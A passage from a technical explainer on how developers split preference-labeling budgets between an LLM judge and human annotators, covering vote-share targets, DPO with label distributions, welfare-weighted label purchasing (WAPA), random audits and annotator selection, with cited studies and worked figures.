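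(1 − sum of squared shares)/(evidence + 1)²,

where the evidence is five plus the number of human labels already bought.

| Estimated split | Human labels so far | Value of the next label |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 90/10 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 50/50 | 10 | 0.002 |

An evenly split item falls from first to last in the ranking as it goes from no labels to ten. Under the majority rule, its value would have been zero from the start.

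Lail tested several rules for sending 10% of 3,113 ChaosNLI items to people. Ranking items by the judge's ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.3 for random choice, 8.2 for total uncertainty and 8.1 for the judge's stated confidence. But choosing the items with the fewest human labels removed 14.3, so a developer may not need the model. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged over 90 out of 100 in stated confidence, but its predicted splits were about three times as far from the human splits as those from a sample of 50 people would be.

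### Which router keeps which items with people

The outcome depends on both the signal the router uses and the goal it serves.

| Goal or signal | Hard items | Contested items |
|---|---|---|
| Most labels matching the majority | Go to people if the available annotators beat the judge | Stay with the judge |
| Judge's confidence | Go to people unless the judge is confidently wrong | Go to people somewhat more often than average, but most stay |
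| Disagreement among judges | Go to people unless the judges share the error | As above, and more often if the judges take different perspectives |
| Filtering by agreement | Disappear, or keep a shared error | Disappear, or look settled |
| Estimating an average, such as a win rate | Go to people if the judge's label is likely to differ from theirs | Among the most likely to go to people |
| Estimating how people are split | Get a few votes if the split is unknown | Get the first votes, until the split is clear |

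A better judge would fix much of the middle column but not the first entry in the last column. Even if the judge predicted exactly how people were divided, a router that measures gain by agreement with the majority would correctly estimate no gain from asking them. To keep contested items with people, the developer has to change how the router measures gain or reserve part of the human budget for those items.

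## Ways to keep people and disagreements in the human share

Developers can keep more of the contested items with people by changing the router's target from the majority's choice to the full split of opinion, choosing which annotators to buy labels from as well as which items to label, reserving part of the budget for random review, or choosing annotators with differing views. Each option takes money or accuracy from something else.

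### Matching the split of opinion

Suppose 60% of people prefer output A and the judge picks A. If the target is the majority's choice, the judge is already right, and replacing its label with human votes can only make the label worse. But the judge may still be far off if the target is the 60/40 split.

Say the judge predicts a 90/10 split, and the developer gives this prediction the weight of five human labels, which is about what Lail measured on ChaosNLI. After n human votes, the estimate of A's share is (4.5 + votes for A)/(5 + n). Its expected squared error is

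(2.25 + 0.24n)/(5 + n)²,

where 2.25 comes from the judge's 30-point error and 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4, the variance of a single vote.

| Human votes | Chance that their majority picks A | Typical error in A's estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (judge only) | 100% | 30 points |
| 1 | 60% | 26 points |
| 3 | 65% | 22 points |
| 5 | 68% | 19 points |
| 11 | 75% | 14 points |

The first vote lowers the expected squared error by 0.021 and the twelfth by only 0.001.

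Training on the split requires only a small change to DPO. If q is the share of people who prefer A, the loss becomes

−q log σ(β(a − b)) − (1 − q) log σ(−β(a − b)),

with a now standing for output A and b for output B. Keeping one record per vote has the same effect, because six records that favor A and four that favor B average out to q = 0.6. The developer only has to avoid collapsing the votes into one label.

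The number of votes an item needs depends on what the model should learn. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained a small language model on ChaosNLI with vote shares from 3 to 100 annotators per item. About ten annotators gave 87–95% of the possible improvement in matching the human split, but learning which items people disagree on took 20 to 50 annotators. Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact numbers, to hold elsewhere.

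Label smoothing, a free alternative to real vote shares, moves every label a fixed distance toward an even split, but it didn't help the model identify disputed items. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.45 to 0.49 with smoothing, 0.49 with plain majority labels and 0.64 with real vote shares. The heaviest smoothing matched the most disputed third of items slightly better than vote shares did, but its error on the clearest third was more than twice as large.

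Ten votes on an item cost $13 at $1.30 each, so the $1,900 from the first budget example would cover only 146 of 10,000 items. A developer can save money by buying three votes first, then seven more only when those three disagree. An item that splits people 95/5 then takes four votes on average, and one that splits them 60/40 takes eight. This method misses the 28% of 60/40 items on which the first three people happen to agree.

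The judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to which items need these votes. Lail had GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of 500 biased three-sided dice and predict how 100 rolls of each would turn out. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 0.4 when the only information was that the die was weighted, but its predictions were equally far off in both cases. Lail's estimate of the judge's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's error, but the method was also given the type of description, which was a strong clue.

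### Buying labels person by person

Ding and colleagues treat a disagreement between two people as two queries, one for each person, so neither answer counts as a mistake. The developer then has to decide whose labels to buy. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), measures how well the current labels represent each person:

quality = 1 − average squared error of the labels for that person.

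An AI label is the probability that a person prefers one output to another. If the AI gives output A a probability of 0.7 and the person prefers A, the squared error is 0.09. A purchased human label counts as having no error.

A welfare function combines everyone's quality into one number:

welfare = sum over people of weight × (quality + 0.5)^ρ / ρ,

with a logarithm in place of the power when ρ is zero. The developer controls two settings. The first, γ, is the weight of people in a chosen target group relative to everyone else. The other, ρ, determines how much extra an improvement counts when it goes to someone whose labels are poor. At ρ = 1, it counts the same for everyone.

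At ρ = −5, a small improvement counts 1.6 times as much for a person with a quality of 0.75 as for one with 0.85. If the person with 0.85 is in the target group and γ is 2, their label still comes first.

The developer can't know the error of an AI label before buying the human one, so WAPA estimates it with three other models. If the AI labeler gives A a probability p and the other models give it μ on average, the estimated error is

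μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

This is 0.46 when p is 0.8 and μ is 0.3, 0.09 when both are 0.9, and 0.25 when both are 0.5. A query on which all the models are unsure therefore keeps a substantial value.

WAPA buys the label with the largest estimated gain in welfare, updates that person's quality and repeats until the budget runs out. Each further label for the same person adds no more than the previous one, so WAPA never has to buy a label with a small gain to reach one with a larger gain. Ding and colleagues use this to prove that, given the estimates, WAPA buys the best possible set of labels.

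They also proved that maximizing average quality can leave a group below a standard that the budget could have met. Their proof uses two people and a budget for one label. Suppose Ann's quality is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.4, and the standards are 1 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben. Buying Ann's label raises her quality to 1, which meets both standards and gives an average of 0.7. A developer who maximizes the average will instead buy Ben's label, which raises the average to 0.9 but leaves Ann at 0.8, below her standard.

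Giving Ann more than three times Ben's weight would solve this. Ding and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist whenever the budget can meet every group's standard and each person belongs to exactly one group. The weights are hard to find, because they depend on errors the developer doesn't know yet.

In this example, the person left short was better represented from the start. The theorem therefore supports priority weights, but it doesn't show that averages neglect the people who are served worst. With a strongly negative ρ, Ben would also be chosen, whatever the weights.

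### What the welfare settings changed

The main tests used fictional users whose preferences came from a language model. The target group was a random tenth of them. The table shows label quality, from 0 to 100, for the collection of African users.

| Labels bought | All users | Worst-served tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20%, at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
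| 20%, WAPA with γ = 1, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20%, WAPA with γ = 2, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Across the four main collections, raising γ to 2 with ρ at 1 improved the target group's labels by 9 to 10 points. But over a third of the budget then went to a tenth of the users, and quality fell both on average and for the worst-served tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-served tenth and 0.4 to 0.6 points on average, but lowered quality for the target group.

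Ding and colleagues also used real survey data, in which 3,130 Americans each answered 30 multiple-choice questions. Changing both settings together improved results for the target group by 8 to 10 points and for the worst-served tenth by about 1 to 3, while the average fell by half a point or less.

The effect on trained models was much smaller. The 75–86% recovery described earlier came from the second pair of settings, but the gap between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels was less than two points. Buying labels at random produced a model within about a point of the one trained only on true labels. In the two collections where the researchers varied γ and ρ further, no measure of the trained model's quality for its training users changed by more than 0.13 points. There is good evidence that the settings change whose labels a developer buys, but little evidence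 that they change which users the trained model works well for.

The researchers simulated every purchase by revealing a label already in the dataset, and they didn't train models on the survey answers.

In a small human evaluation, 13 people ranked answers that four trained models wrote for fictional users, without knowing which model wrote which. They gave 128 rankings of 96 cases. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 2.30 for WAPA, 2.31 for all true labels, 2.65 for labels chosen by the AI's uncertainty and 2.75 for random ones. The model with all true labels came first 38% of the time, and WAPA's came first 27% of the time.

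This is weak evidence. The researchers chose the cases partly for readability, and 76 of the 96 had only one rater. On the 20 cases with several raters, the raters agreed on which of two answers was better only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Raters also judged whether an answer suited a written profile, which isn't the same as asking the users themselves.

WAPA's extra computing is cheap compared with human labels. The three reference models used about 510 million tokens on the fictional users. That would cost at most about $300 at the earlier price for Qwen-3-32B, though these models probably cost more. At $1.30 each, the 20% of labels would have cost $67,000. WAPA also requires the developer to be able to send a particular query to a particular person, which is harder in practice.

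### Reserving a random share for review

A developer can also send people a random share of the items that the router would leave to the judge. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the router accepted 1,638 of the AI's verdicts, of which about 125 were wrong. A 5% audit would cover 82 of the accepted verdicts, including about six confident errors. At 5.5 ratings per sentence and 68 cents per rating, the audit would cost about $307, on top of the $1,047 for the escalated sentences.

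Recognizing those errors is harder. The crowdworkers' majority was right on 82.2% of the accepted sentences. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, the crowdworkers would disagree with the AI on about five of its six errors, but also on 13 or 14 of its correct verdicts. The developer might conclude that the AI is wrong on 23% of the accepted sentences, when the true figure is about 8%. Having trained fact-checkers settle the 18 or 19 disagreements would solve most of this problem.

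Even then, six errors in 82 sentences are consistent with a true error rate from 3% to 15%, and about 119 errors would remain in the accepted labels. So a random audit is mainly useful for learning about the judge.

The audit's biggest advantage is that every type of query keeps receiving human labels. In the earlier example, an evenly split type of query had a 19% chance of going to the judge permanently after five human labels. With a 5% audit, the next 400 queries of that type would bring in 20 more human labels. The judge would match 16 or more of those by luck only 0.6% of the time.

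The audit also shows whether the judge favors one side of a dispute. In the earlier example, disputes about refusals were evenly split, but the judge chose compliance 79% of the time. Auditing 50 of these pairs would be enough to reveal that difference, which requires 1,000 such pairs at a 5% audit rate.

In the worked example with 1,000 items and 200 human labels, the best router reached 83% accuracy. If the developer reserves 50 of those labels for items chosen at random from those left to the judge, accuracy drops moderately, to 82.2%. About 12 of the 50 labels go to contested items, which would otherwise have received no human labels.

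An audit can also review some items more often than others and correct for the unequal rates with inverse-probability weighting. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives every item a minimum chance of review and raises that chance where human labels are hard to predict. Its confidence interval stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop buying labels as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

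On Chatbot Arena comparisons, this method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. The freedom to stop at any time requires many more labels, though. If the developer fixes the sample size in advance, about 385 random human labels give a 95% interval of that width for a win rate, even without a judge.

### Choosing annotators for their range of views

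When an item gets several votes, the developer can also choose who casts them. van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, select an item, then select one annotator to label it, and repeat. They compared random selection with three other rules:

- Label minority picks the annotator who has most often given the label that is rarest in the data so far.
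- Semantic diversity picks the annotator whose previous items are least like the new one.
- Representation diversity picks the annotator whose previous items and labels are least like those of the other available annotators.

The clearest results come from 990 chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, with about 73 ratings each. In the table, mismatch is the distance between the trained model's predictions and people's labels, so lower is better. The last column shows how often the collected labels had about the right amount of disagreement near the end of the process.

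| Choice of annotator | Labels saved | Mismatch, overall split | Mismatch, worst-served tenth of annotators | Disagreement about right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators | – | 0.105 | 0.479 | – |
| Random | 37% | 0.100 | 0.453 | 64% |
| Label minority | 33% | 0.101 | 0.450 | 57% |
| Semantic diversity | 36% | 0.103 | 0.447 | 62% |
| Representation diversity | 30% | 0.142 | 0.370 | 17% |

Random selection did about as well as two of the three rules, so most of the savings seem to come from buying votes one at a time. Representation diversity served the worst-served annotators much better but matched the overall split less closely.

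It also exaggerated disagreement. Suppose 40% of annotators hold the minority view on an item and the developer is twice as likely to pick them as the others. The minority will then cast 57% of the votes and look like a majority. The developer can correct this by weighting the votes if it knows each annotator's chance of being chosen.

Early on, selecting by label minority or representation diversity came slightly closer to the right amount of disagreement than random selection did. A developer might therefore start with one of these methods and switch to random selection later, although van der Meer and colleagues didn't test this.

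Choosing annotators made little difference on two other datasets, about moral values and hate speech. Each item in those datasets had only three or four labels, which left few annotators to choose from. All the tests used existing labels instead of collecting new ones.

### Which remedies researchers have tested on real preferences

Of these approaches, human audits have been tested most directly on real preference data, though the audits were mostly targeted rather than purely random. Besides the test by Gao and colleagues, *AURA* (2026) tests a method for choosing which of a judge's labels people should verify. On MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the method had people verify about 3% of the labels and usually matched or beat methods that used 3%, 20% or 80%.

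*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes groups of reward models trained on real preference data, using the share of annotators who preferred each output. One of its datasets, MultiPref, has four annotators per pair, so it gives only a rough estimate of that share.

The WAPA tests used fictional users and survey answers, and the annotator selection tests used safety, moral and hate speech judgments. Neither method has yet been shown to work on real people's choices between AI outputs.

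There is some evidence that who annotates matters for those choices. *Whose Gold?* found that crowdworkers and experts picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the MultiPref pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. Some of these reversals may be chance, since two unanimous pairs of annotators from a single population split 60/40 would still pick opposite winners 43% of the time. Both groups also ranked the six models in the dataset the same way, so a developer who needs only a ranking may not need to choose annotators this carefully.

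*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) makes a better test possible with a preference dataset of 3,603 annotators, in which 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators each. It also reports that in PRISM, an earlier dataset built to include diverse annotators, the AI-written outputs were so similar that standard training methods struggled to learn differences in people's values. Choosing annotators can't solve this problem, so a developer who wants those differences in the data has to offer annotators outputs that reflect them.
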